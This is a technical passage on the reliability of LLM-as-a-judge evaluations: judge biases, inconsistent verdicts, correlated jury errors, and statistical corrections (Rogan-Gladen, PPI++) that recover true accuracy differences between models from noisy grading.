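Asking a judge to pick a winner instead of giving a score avoids the problem of the scale, but the resulting win rate can look more decisive than the judge's scores would justify. In Yagubyan's study, the average scores of two competing responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet the same judges usually named a winner when comparing the responses directly, even though they could have declared a tie.

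### When the judge disagrees with the answer key

A judge does not always follow the reference it receives. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answers in four question sets with wrong ones, then had 13 judges grade responses against them. Because the task is to check agreement with the reference, a judge should pass any response that matches it, even if the reference is wrong. In one example, a judge failed the response "Lando Norris" although the reference was also "Lando Norris".

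With the original reference answers, the judges' grades were mostly more than 90% accurate. When the researchers replaced each reference with an unrelated answer of the same type, such as another person's name, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets.

Real answer keys rarely contain absurd errors, so a second test that used plausible mistakes as the wrong references is more informative. The table shows how often three judges passed a response to a SciQ question in each situation.

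| | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-72B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reference, right response | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Right reference, wrong response | 1.0% | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Wrong reference, wrong response that matches it | 60.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Wrong reference, right response | 6.3% | 59.2% | 3.6% |

GPT-5 followed the reference answer whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o graded just as well when the reference was right, but when the reference was wrong, GPT-4o marked wrong almost all the true answers and many of the false answers that matched the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B passed most answers of both kinds, partly because it was generally lenient.

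On items in a frozen suite whose reference answer is wrong, a judge like GPT-5 would therefore grade much like exact match, while a judge like Qwen-2.5-72B would often pass a correct response. Qwen-2.5-72B's grades on these items would be more accurate, but it also passes 31% of plausible wrong answers when the reference is right.

The judges could follow a reference. When the researchers replaced the reference with an answer the judge itself had given, almost all the loss disappeared. Telling GPT-4o to ignore its own knowledge reduced its loss on SciQ with unrelated references from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason before answering increased the loss to 66.2. Models trained to reason did better. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points in the same test, compared with 13.8 for its reasoning version.

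### The same input, different verdicts

LLM judges make both random and systematic errors. They sometimes give different verdicts on the same input, and they can also be consistently biased, for example towards longer responses. Judging the same input several times and taking the majority verdict reduces the random errors but not the bias.

To measure how much verdicts vary, Yagubyan had two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at the default temperature of 1. Both responses were good, which made the comparisons harder than usual. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from that judge's majority verdict on the same question. The rate was 2.9% for about half of the questions and 23.6% for the rest.

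Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict helps much more on some items than on others. If a judge picks response A in 80% of single trials, the majority of three trials will be A 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 will be A 99% of the time. If the judge picks A in only 55% of trials, even the majority of 11 will be A only 63% of the time.

In Yagubyan's data, a single trial matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement with that majority took 3 trials, and reaching 95% took 11. On the harder half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. (The paper's abstract gives 15 trials as enough for 95%, which does not match its table.) Judging every item 11 times would be wasteful, so a sensible plan is to judge each item a few times and run more trials on those where the verdicts differ. But a comparison that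 stays split after 15 trials may be a near-tie, and recording it as a tie loses little.

These figures may overstate how much verdicts vary by chance. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses from trial to trial, so a judge that consistently favored whichever response came first would also appear inconsistent.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

In Yagubyan's study, setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the majority to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Verdicts still varied even though a model at temperature zero always chooses the most probable next token, which should make a judge deterministic.

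The likely cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. Some models also send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and the choice of parts can depend on the other requests. Different machines may also round differently.

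These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable next words ranks first. A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict then continues from a different word and may reach a different conclusion. Ayyagari lists these mechanisms as probable causes but did not test them separately.

Ayyagari's main experiment measured how much verdicts still vary between runs when an evaluator fixes everything they can. Four judges, each held to one version at temperature zero, compared stored responses from ten models with a baseline model's responses. Each judge made every comparison ten times. The table gives the probability that two runs disagreed about the same comparison.

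| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed |

These percentages are not directly comparable with Yagubyan's. If ten verdicts split eight to two, 20% of them differ from the majority, but 36% of the pairs disagree. The true rates may also be somewhat higher, because the provider may have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again.

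Most of this inconsistency cancels out over hundreds of items. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same model came first in all ten runs, and the top three and top five contained the same models each time. The order changed only between models with nearly equal win rates. Llama-4-Maverick and Llama-3.3-70B, whose win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 39.6% and 39.3%, swapped places in four of the ten runs. Rankings were less stable with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. When its runs on Arena-Hard were compared in pairs, the top three differed in more than half of the pairs. An evaluator can find out how noisy a judge is by running it a few times on stored responses, without rerunning the candidate models.

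### Position, length and family

Checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts doesn't reveal position bias, the tendency to favor a response because of where it appears. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable but no more accurate than chance. Norman and colleagues found milder versions of this in real judges. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of the 16 judges they tested for it, 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. On their measure of bias, 0 means that the first response won half the time and 0.5 means that it won always or never. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for self-agreement and 0.125 for position bias.

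Yang and colleagues measured position effects by reversing the order of each pair and counting how often the judge's choice changed. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 changed its choice on 32.0% of the pairs, and the MiniMax models on 11.7% to 14.7%. The more accurate judges changed their choice less often, but the newest MiniMax model, M2.7, had the highest rate of the four MiniMax models.

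Norman and colleagues also tested MiniMax M2.7 and measured a position bias of only 0.020. They used different questions, but the two measures can differ even on the same data. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It chooses the response shown first both times on 8 pairs, the response shown second both times on 6, and sticks to the same response on the other 86. Reversing the order changes its choice on 14% of the pairs, but the response shown first wins 102 of the 200 verdicts, or 51%, so the bias score is only 0.01. The low score suggests that order effects mostly cancel in an average over many items, but it is little evidence that any one verdict is trustworthy.

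Position bias is the easiest bias to remove. An evaluator can judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. Shuffling the order at random requires only one judgment per pair. It turns a fixed bias into random inconsistency, which repeated judging can reduce.

The evidence on length is harder to reconcile. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two responses (about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges). They conclude that a preference for long answers is now a minor concern, at least under the one rubric they used. But when Yang and colleagues added meaningless padding to responses, their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and still about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

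Ayyagari's data also suggest that length can matter in a close comparison. On AlpacaEval 2, all three judges preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, whose responses were 43% shorter. On prompts where each model's response was about as long as the baseline's, two of the three preferred Opus 4.5. Some of the extra length may have been useful content, so this does not prove bias. But an overall correlation close to zero does not rule out an effect on a comparison between two models whose responses differ greatly in length. If a new model writes much longer answers than its predecessor, comparing their win rates on responses of similar length is an easy check.

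A preference for related models is the hardest bias to establish. In Ayyagari's experiment, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges put Qwen3-235B ahead. This fits self-preference, but a length limit had cut off some responses, and the judges may have differed in how they treated unfinished answers. Yagubyan's study has a similar ambiguity. GPT-4o-mini favoured response A on 72% of the questions, which the paper interprets as a preference for the first position, but GPT-4o-mini had also written all the A responses. Separating the two explanations would require judges from several families and responses from models unrelated to any of them.

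### Why larger juries add little

Some evaluators use a jury, meaning they take a majority vote among several judges or several runs of one judge. If each of three jurors is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. In practice, jurors tend to make the same mistakes, and Yang and colleagues measured how much this reduces the benefit.

They used a number, ρ, for the correlation between jurors' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the jurors are always right or wrong together. Their model gives each item its own difficulty. If p is the judge's overall accuracy, the chance q that a juror is right varies from item to item according to a beta distribution:

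q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1.

If each juror independently grades a given item correctly with probability q, the majority of three jurors is right on that item with probability 3q² − 2q³. Averaging this over all items gives the jury's accuracy, just as averaging q gives p, the accuracy of a single juror. When the correlation ρ between jurors' errors is close to 1, q is close to 0 or 1 on almost every item, so the jurors are nearly always right or wrong together and extra votes rarely change the verdict. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, the jury's accuracy is 80.5%, compared with 80% for a single juror.

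This is close to what happens in practice. For repeated runs of one judge on LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models, even though the researchers raised the temperature to make the votes vary. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The formula that assumes independence differed from the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, and the corrected formula differed by 0.8.

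Juries that mixed different models also fell short of what independent voting would predict, perhaps because all the jurors received the same prompt and the same items misled them. In Lee and colleagues' test with wrong references, taking a majority over several reasoned verdicts reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ only from 66.2 points to 65.4, because the model rejected the reference for the same reason nearly every time.

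This is consistent with Yagubyan's finding that 11 votes were clearly better than one, because Yagubyan compared the votes with the judge's own long-run majority, while Yang and colleagues compared them with the dataset's labels. More votes bring an evaluator closer to what the judge usually concludes, so if the judge is usually wrong about an item, they make the wrong verdict more likely.

### Is a newer judge a better one?

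A better judge might help where votes add little, so Yang and colleagues tested whether each step up in their two series made the judge more accurate. They used four datasets: LLMBar; PandaLM, which covers a broad range of instructions; a sample of human preferences from Chatbot Arena; and 200 technical-support answers graded on a three-level scale.

Eighteen statistical tests compared pairs of neighbouring models. After correction for the number of tests, only the upgrade from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed a reliable gain, and only on two datasets, LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release differed from its predecessor by more than 2.2 points.

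The largest Qwen3 model was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (67.8% versus 46.3%) but less accurate on PandaLM (76.9% versus 77.9%) and on the technical-support answers (53.0% versus 59.5%), though the last two differences could be chance. Two other judges were added for comparison, and no judge came first on every dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena.

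These tests could have missed small improvements, especially on LLMBar's 419 pairs, and two model families are a narrow basis for a general rule. In Norman and colleagues' study, the differences were much larger on problems with objectively correct answers, where GPT-4o agreed with the labels 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 agreed 81% of the time. A newer judge is most likely to help when it has to work out the answer itself. For other kinds of grading, an evaluator would have to test the new judge on their own items before assuming its marks are more accurate.

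## How do grading errors distort the difference between two models, and can they be corrected?

Grading errors can hide real progress or show gains that did not happen, as the exact-match comparisons showed. A short formula gives the size of the distortion for any grader that marks responses correct or incorrect, including exact match, unit tests and LLM judges.

### From accuracy to score

Let θ be a model's true accuracy, q1 the grader's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. Marks of "correct" come from two places. The grader passes a share q1 of the correct responses, which adds q1·θ to the score. It also passes a share 1 − q0 of the incorrect responses, which adds (1 − q0)(1 − θ). The expected score p is the sum, and collecting the terms in θ gives

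p = J·θ + (1 − q0), where J = q1 + q0 − 1.

J is Youden's index, also called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for an uninformative one, such as a grader that passes everything.

Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, so that J is 0.85. A model that got every item wrong would score 10%, and a perfect model would score 95%. The grader squeezes 100 points of accuracy into 85 points of score. If a model's true accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, its score rises from 69.5% to 72.9%, and the gain of 4 points reads as 3.4. The term 1 − q0 is the same in both scores, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves

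difference in score = J × difference in accuracy.

When the error rates are the same for both models, called constant error, the order of the models does not change. But a real gain becomes harder to tell from chance, because a low J shrinks the measured gain without shrinking the random variation proportionally.

The first score in the example, 69.5%, is almost right only because false passes add 3 points and false failures take away 3.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the accuracy at which the two errors cancel exactly, which is (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), or 67% for this grader. Models below that point get scores that are too high, and models above it get scores that are too low. A leaderboard whose models improve past that point will overrate the early ones and underrate the later ones, even if the grader never changes.

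### Different error rates for different models

Suppose two models both answer 70% of the items correctly, and an exact-match grader never passes a wrong answer, so the formula reduces to p = q1·θ. If the grader recognises 98% of the first model's correct answers but only 92% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes its final answer in bold, the scores are 68.6% and 64.4%. This differential error makes the second model score 4.2 points lower, even though the two are equally accurate.

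The general rule needs one more quantity, the amount by which the grader overstates a given model:

b = (1 − q0)(1 − θ) − (1 − q1)·θ.

False passes raise b and false failures lower it. The measured difference between two models' scores equals the true difference plus the difference in b. In the Llama-3 mathematics comparison described earlier, b was far lower for the larger model, although the same rule graded both.

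In this formula, the effect of each kind of grading error also depends on the models' accuracy. At 70% accuracy, each point of lost sensitivity lowers the score by 0.7 points, while each point of lost specificity raises it by only 0.3. On a very hard suite, where models get 10% right, the score falls by 0.1 points for each point of lost sensitivity and rises by 0.9 for each point of lost specificity. A fall in specificity from 99% to 95% would then add 3.6 points, which could be mistaken for a major improvement in the model.

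Differential error can also hide a real improvement. If the true accuracy of the model in the first example rises from 70% to 74% while the grader's sensitivity falls from 95% to about 90.4%, the model's score stays at 69.5%.

### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Evaluators often validate a grader with one number, such as its overall agreement with human marks. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested whether such a number is enough to make a comparison reliable. Six models answered 180 questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists under six prompts. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims, using rules and, for ambiguous cases, an LLM judge. The study compared prompts rather than models, but the same algebra applies to both.

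In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that deserved a flag with the share of responses deserving a flag that the scorer caught, and a perfect score is 1. The scorer wrongly flagged 2.6% of the sound responses under one prompt and 33.3% under another, but each prompt had only 48 responses, so this difference could be due to chance.

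A separate sample of 300 model-question pairs gave firmer evidence by comparing a neutral prompt, which asked the model to reconsider, with one that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The second prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points under the scorer's marks and 2.3 points under the reference marks. The scorer therefore overstated the increase by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other differences had the same sign under both sets of marks, although one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0 under the reference marks.

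The reference marks came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, and no person checked them. Grading with a second model, MiniMax M3, also gave a difference of 2.3 points, but both models could make the same mistakes. The study is good evidence that a grader with a high F1 can still disagree greatly with the reference marks about the difference between two models, but weaker evidence of the true size of the effect.

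Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how much a judge with a given agreement rate could distort a comparison. If a judge marks a share r of a model's responses correctly, its errors could still all raise the score or all lower it, so the score could be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. At worst, the judge overrates one model and underrates the other, so their order is guaranteed to be right only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). With 95% agreement, that is 10 points. To guarantee the order of two models four points apart, the judge would need more than 98% agreement on both. Most judges will do better than this, but we can't tell from the agreement figure alone whether a particular judge does.

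Statistical tests on raw judge scores do not correct for grading errors. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that such tests report nonexistent differences too often. For judges that give numerical ratings, the risk was highest at levels of agreement with people that researchers usually call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias can produce a statistically significant difference.

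### A fixed judge and ever better candidates

Error rates can also depend on how good the candidate model is compared with the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

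The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. A judge of this kind tended to inflate the scores of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It deflated the scores of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. Models from the judge's own family often gained the most.

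To illustrate the effect on a leaderboard with an invented example, suppose the judge would answer 80% of the items correctly and passes a response only if it matches the judge's own answer. A stronger model correctly answers every item that a weaker one does, and when two models are both wrong on an item, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| True accuracy of the candidate | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
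|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the fixed judge | 72% | 82% | 92% | 86% | 80% |

Up to 80% accuracy, the candidate is right only where the judge is right, so the judge passes all its correct answers and some of its wrong ones. Beyond that point, every new correct answer is on an item that the judge gets wrong. Sensitivity drops from 100% to 89% and then to 80%, and the score falls as the models improve. Dorner and colleagues prove a stronger result for questions with two possible answers, where a judge ranks models strictly better than itself in exactly the reverse order.

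If the candidate's right answers were unrelated to the judge's, with everything else the same, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% would raise the score by 6.8 points instead of lowering it by 6. Most pairs of models probably fall between these extremes. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, to grade the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

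These experiments use the judge's own answers as the key, which is harsher than ordinary judging. A judge that reads a full solution may recognise that it is right even if it could not have found it. Giving the judge a correct reference answer removes most of the problem. The risk is greatest for a leaderboard that keeps one judge for years and gives it no reference answers. As candidates approach the judge's ability, their scores would level off, and readers could easily mistake this for a slowdown in the models' progress.

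A judge's scores can reflect a candidate's similarity to the judge as well as its accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similarly pairs of models answer, and found an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores and a candidate's similarity to that judge. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the candidates' accuracy. Two equally accurate models can get different scores because one makes more of the same mistakes as the judge.

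There is also direct evidence that judges can do worse on newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on responses from older, weaker models to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The judges had to pick the correct response from a pair written by one model. Their accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points on responses from newer, stronger models, across all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods. Retraining on newer responses improved accuracy in every case. General-purpose models that follow a grading prompt may lose less accuracy, since they are not specialised in one generation of responses, but the study did not test them.

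### Working back from score to accuracy

If an evaluator knows the grader's error rates, they can solve the formula for θ:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q1 + q0 − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the first example, it gives (0.695 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.70 and (0.729 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.74, which recovers the full four-point difference.

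In practice, the error rates have to come from a calibration set, a group of responses that both people and the judge have marked. The procedure has four steps:

1. People mark a sample of responses, without seeing the judge's marks.
2. The judge marks the same responses. The share of truly correct ones that it passes estimates q1, and the share of truly incorrect ones that it fails estimates q0.
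3. The judge marks the whole suite, which gives p.
4. The evaluator puts the three numbers into the formula.

Each of the three numbers is an estimate, and the uncertainty of the result has to reflect them all. Lee, Zeng and colleagues combine them in an interval that, apart from small adjustments, extends on either side of the corrected accuracy by

(1.96/J) × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ].

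Here n is the number of responses in the suite, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of truly incorrect and truly correct responses in the calibration set. The first term under the root is sampling error from the suite, and the other two come from the limited number of human marks. Dividing by J inflates all three. The adjustments keep estimates from small samples from looking too certain, for example by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating each error rate.

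In the example, calibrating the grader on 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses leaves an uncertainty of about 4.1 points either way from the human marks alone. Sampling error on a 500-item suite raises this to 6.3 points. In simulations with a weaker judge, 200 calibration responses and 1,000 suite responses, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw score missed it almost everywhere.

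One example by Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggests that a calibration set of about 200 responses is enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but its numbers are unusual. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the score is 30%, which such a judge would give to a model that was always wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore 0%, and the interval is narrow partly because it cannot extend below zero. For a score of 70% from the same judge, the main formula gives about 540 calibration responses for an interval of about the same width, even with an unlimited test suite.

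The split between correct and incorrect responses matters less. The researchers suggest a pilot with ten of each to guide the choice of the rest. In the running example, the best split of 200 is about 123 correct and 77 incorrect, which narrows the uncertainty only from 4.1 points to 4.0.

An evaluator who has human marks could also estimate accuracy from those marks alone, which can work better than correcting a mediocre judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compare the two methods for the same number of human marks and an unlimited supply of judge marks. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected judge to give the better estimate, even when the model's accuracy is 50%, the case most favourable to the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On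 AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The calibration responses must also resemble those in the suite. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.916 on the balanced sample but 0.669 on 550 responses that over-represented difficult cases. Hard cases are useful for finding faults in a grader, but using their error rates to correct scores on an ordinary suite would badly overcorrect them.

### Correcting with the average error

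A newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), subtracts the human average from the judge's average on the calibration set, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the remaining responses. It does not need estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose people mark 100 randomly chosen responses from a suite of 500 and pass 70. The judge passes 68 of the same 100, and 69.5% of the other 400. The judge was 2 points too strict on the responses people marked, so the corrected estimate is 69.5 + 2 = 71.5%.

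An improved version, PPI++, starts from the human average and uses the judge for a smaller adjustment:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the calibration set).

In the example, the judge's average is 1.5 points higher on the unchecked responses than on the 100 checked ones, which suggests that the checked responses were slightly worse. The estimate is 71.5% if λ is 1, as before, and 70% if λ is 0, because then only the human marks count. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For this judge, λ would be about 0.67 and the estimate 71.0%. As a judge gets worse, λ approaches 0 and PPI++ relies more on the human marks, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero.

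Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, PPI gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that well-tuned PPI++ is the most precise of the three. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each calibration set held 10% of the votes, or 40 to 50. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. With so few human votes, even PPI++ could not have distinguished two successive versions of a model.

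Rogan–Gladen is the better correction when the calibration responses come from a different model than the one being scored. Suppose people have marked only the older model's responses in the running example. The judge understates that model's accuracy by 0.5 points, and adding 0.5 to the successor's 72.9% gives 73.4%. The true figure is 74%, because the same error rates produce a larger understatement at a higher accuracy. Rogan–Gladen accounts for this and returns 74%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it remains accurate when the share of correct responses changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

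Corrections of this type can save only a limited amount of human work. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate at grading than the candidate is at answering, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human marks needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit may not apply to a judge with a good reference answer. Without references, it applies to the very models people most want to measure, the new ones.

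### A test with known answers

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when an evaluator reuses old human marks for each new model. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration, with the answer key in place of human marks, and the rest to compare the models.

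The judges saw the question and the model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct option. They had no reference answer, so the results provide little evidence about judges that have one.

In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table gives the estimated lead of Gemma 3 in points.

| | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
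|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen 2.5's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, each model's own marks | +14.2 | +13.3 |

The raw scores ranked the two models in the wrong order because the judges marked many of Gemma 3's correct responses as wrong. Mistral Large's sensitivity, the share of correct responses it marked as correct, was 98.8% for Qwen 2.5 and 74.6% for Gemma 3. The other judge showed nearly the same gap even though it belongs to the Gemma family, so bias towards models from the judge's own family was not the cause.

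Using the same calibration for both models made the error worse. When both models are assigned the same error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides the raw difference by J. Mistral Large's J for Qwen 2.5 was 0.382, so the correction turned a raw difference of −12.7 into about −33. Dividing by J recovers the true difference if the error rates really are equal, but here they were not, and it enlarged a difference that the judge's errors had created. The 95% interval, −49 to −19, excluded zero, which made the wrong estimate look certain.

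Giving each model its own error rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting estimate was too imprecise to be useful. With Mistral Large as the judge, J for Gemma 3 was only 0.094, and the interval ran from −64 to +53. PPI++ correctly identified which model was ahead but estimated the lead at nearly three times its true size, with intervals that excluded the true value. With judges this poor, PPI++ relies mainly on the calibration questions, and Gemma 3's lead may have been larger on those by chance.

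The mathematics questions are a better guide to ordinary use because the judges were better and the two models were almost equal, with a true difference of +0.3. Raw scores from Mistral Large gave a difference of −4.6, shared calibration gave −8.9 and PPI++ gave −0.7. The two values of J, 0.40 and 0.52, were close enough to differ by chance, so a routine check would not have revealed a problem with sharing the calibration.

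A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large, as the judge, scored both models about 39 points too high. The errors cancelled, so the raw difference of +2.5 points almost matched the true difference of +2.6. If the judge's error rates had been the same for both models, the raw difference should have been less than half a point.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model, and the difference in J with an interval, before they rely on any corrected comparison. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between a judge's marks and human marks should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. From Fiedler's figures, Mistral Large's squared correlation for Gemma 3's biology responses works out at less than 0.01.

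### Why a new model may need new human marks

Old calibration marks say how the judge treated old responses. If the successor writes longer answers, uses another format or makes subtler mistakes, its error rates may differ, and the correction will carry the mismatch into the result. Fiedler derives the size of the resulting error:

error = [θ × (change in q1) − (1 − θ) × (change in q0)]/J.

In the running example, suppose that the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for the old model but 0.92 for the new one. The new model's true accuracy is 74%, but its raw score is 70.7%, and correcting that score with the old model's error rates gives 71.4%. The true gain is 4 points, the raw gain is 1.2 and the corrected gain is 1.4. The 3-point drop in sensitivity therefore hides most of the improvement, and the correction recovers only 0.2 points of it.

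Switching methods does not avoid this. Fiedler shows that PPI++ is unbiased with another model's calibration marks only if λ equals 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula. Any method that shares calibration has to multiply the raw difference by 1/J, which also enlarges any error the judge introduced. Anchor sets, the fixed responses that evaluators regrade to check whether a judge has changed, do not help either, because they contain none of the new model's responses.

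If the grader's error rates really are the same for both models, a shared correction based on 200 calibration responses adds only about 0.3 points of uncertainty to the four-point difference in the running example. Separate corrections, with 200 fresh marks for each model, add about 5.8 points. However, the assumption of equal error rates is hard to check. Measuring the difference between two sensitivities of 95% and 92% to within 3 points takes about 500 truly correct responses from each model, and a model with 74% accuracy on a 500-item suite produces only 370.

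Evaluators can partly correct for this by estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest. If the new model differs from the old one only in writing more long responses, the old error rates for each group still apply. But each group needs enough human-graded responses, and the evaluator has to guess which features of a response affect the error rate.

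The safer design is to correct the difference directly. People mark both models' responses to the same randomly chosen items. For each item, the evaluator subtracts the difference between the models' human marks from the difference between their judge marks. The evaluator then averages the results and subtracts that average from the raw gap. This works even if the judge treats the models differently. If the judge in the running example makes unrelated errors on the two models and people mark 100 items, the correction alone has an uncertainty of about 7 points either way. With a judge that is wrong on only 2% of responses, the uncertainty would be about 4 points. A small audit like this can expose a distortion as large as the one in Fiedler's biology test, but it cannot confirm a four-point gain. On a suite of a few hundred items, it may be simpler for people to mark everything.

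For exact match, reading the rejected responses is usually enough to correct the grading errors. In the example where two equally good models scored 68.6% and 64.4%, the grader rejected 157 of the first model's 500 responses and 178 of the second's. Reading them would reveal 7 correct answers from the first model and 28 from the second, bringing both totals to 350.

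## How large must a score change be to stand out from chance?

Even with an unbiased grader, a model's score would vary slightly if the evaluator built and ran the test again. The suite could contain other, equally suitable items, the model could answer the same items differently, and an LLM judge could grade the same answers differently. A deterministic grader removes only the last of these sources of variation. These chance errors shrink as the evaluator adds items or runs, but systematic grading errors stay the same size however many items the suite has.

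The method most evaluators use to calculate their size comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the items in a suite as a random sample from a large, imaginary pool of similar items. Let x be a model's average mark on an item over many runs, σ² the variance of its marks around that average, and n the number of items. Then

variance of the score = (Var(x) + average σ²)/n.

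The first term comes from differences in difficulty between items, and the second from variation in the model's answers and any inconsistency in the judge. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. By convention, a change is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when nothing has really changed.

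### The four-point rise, item by item

Take the model that scored 70% on 500 items and the successor that scored 74%. If each had answered its own separate set of 500 items, the calculation would be:

- Standard error of the first score: √(0.70 × 0.30/500) = 2.05 points.
- Standard error of the second: √(0.74 × 0.26/500) = 1.96 points.
- Standard error of the difference: √(2.05² + 1.96²) = 2.84 points.
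- Ratio: 4/2.84 = 1.4.

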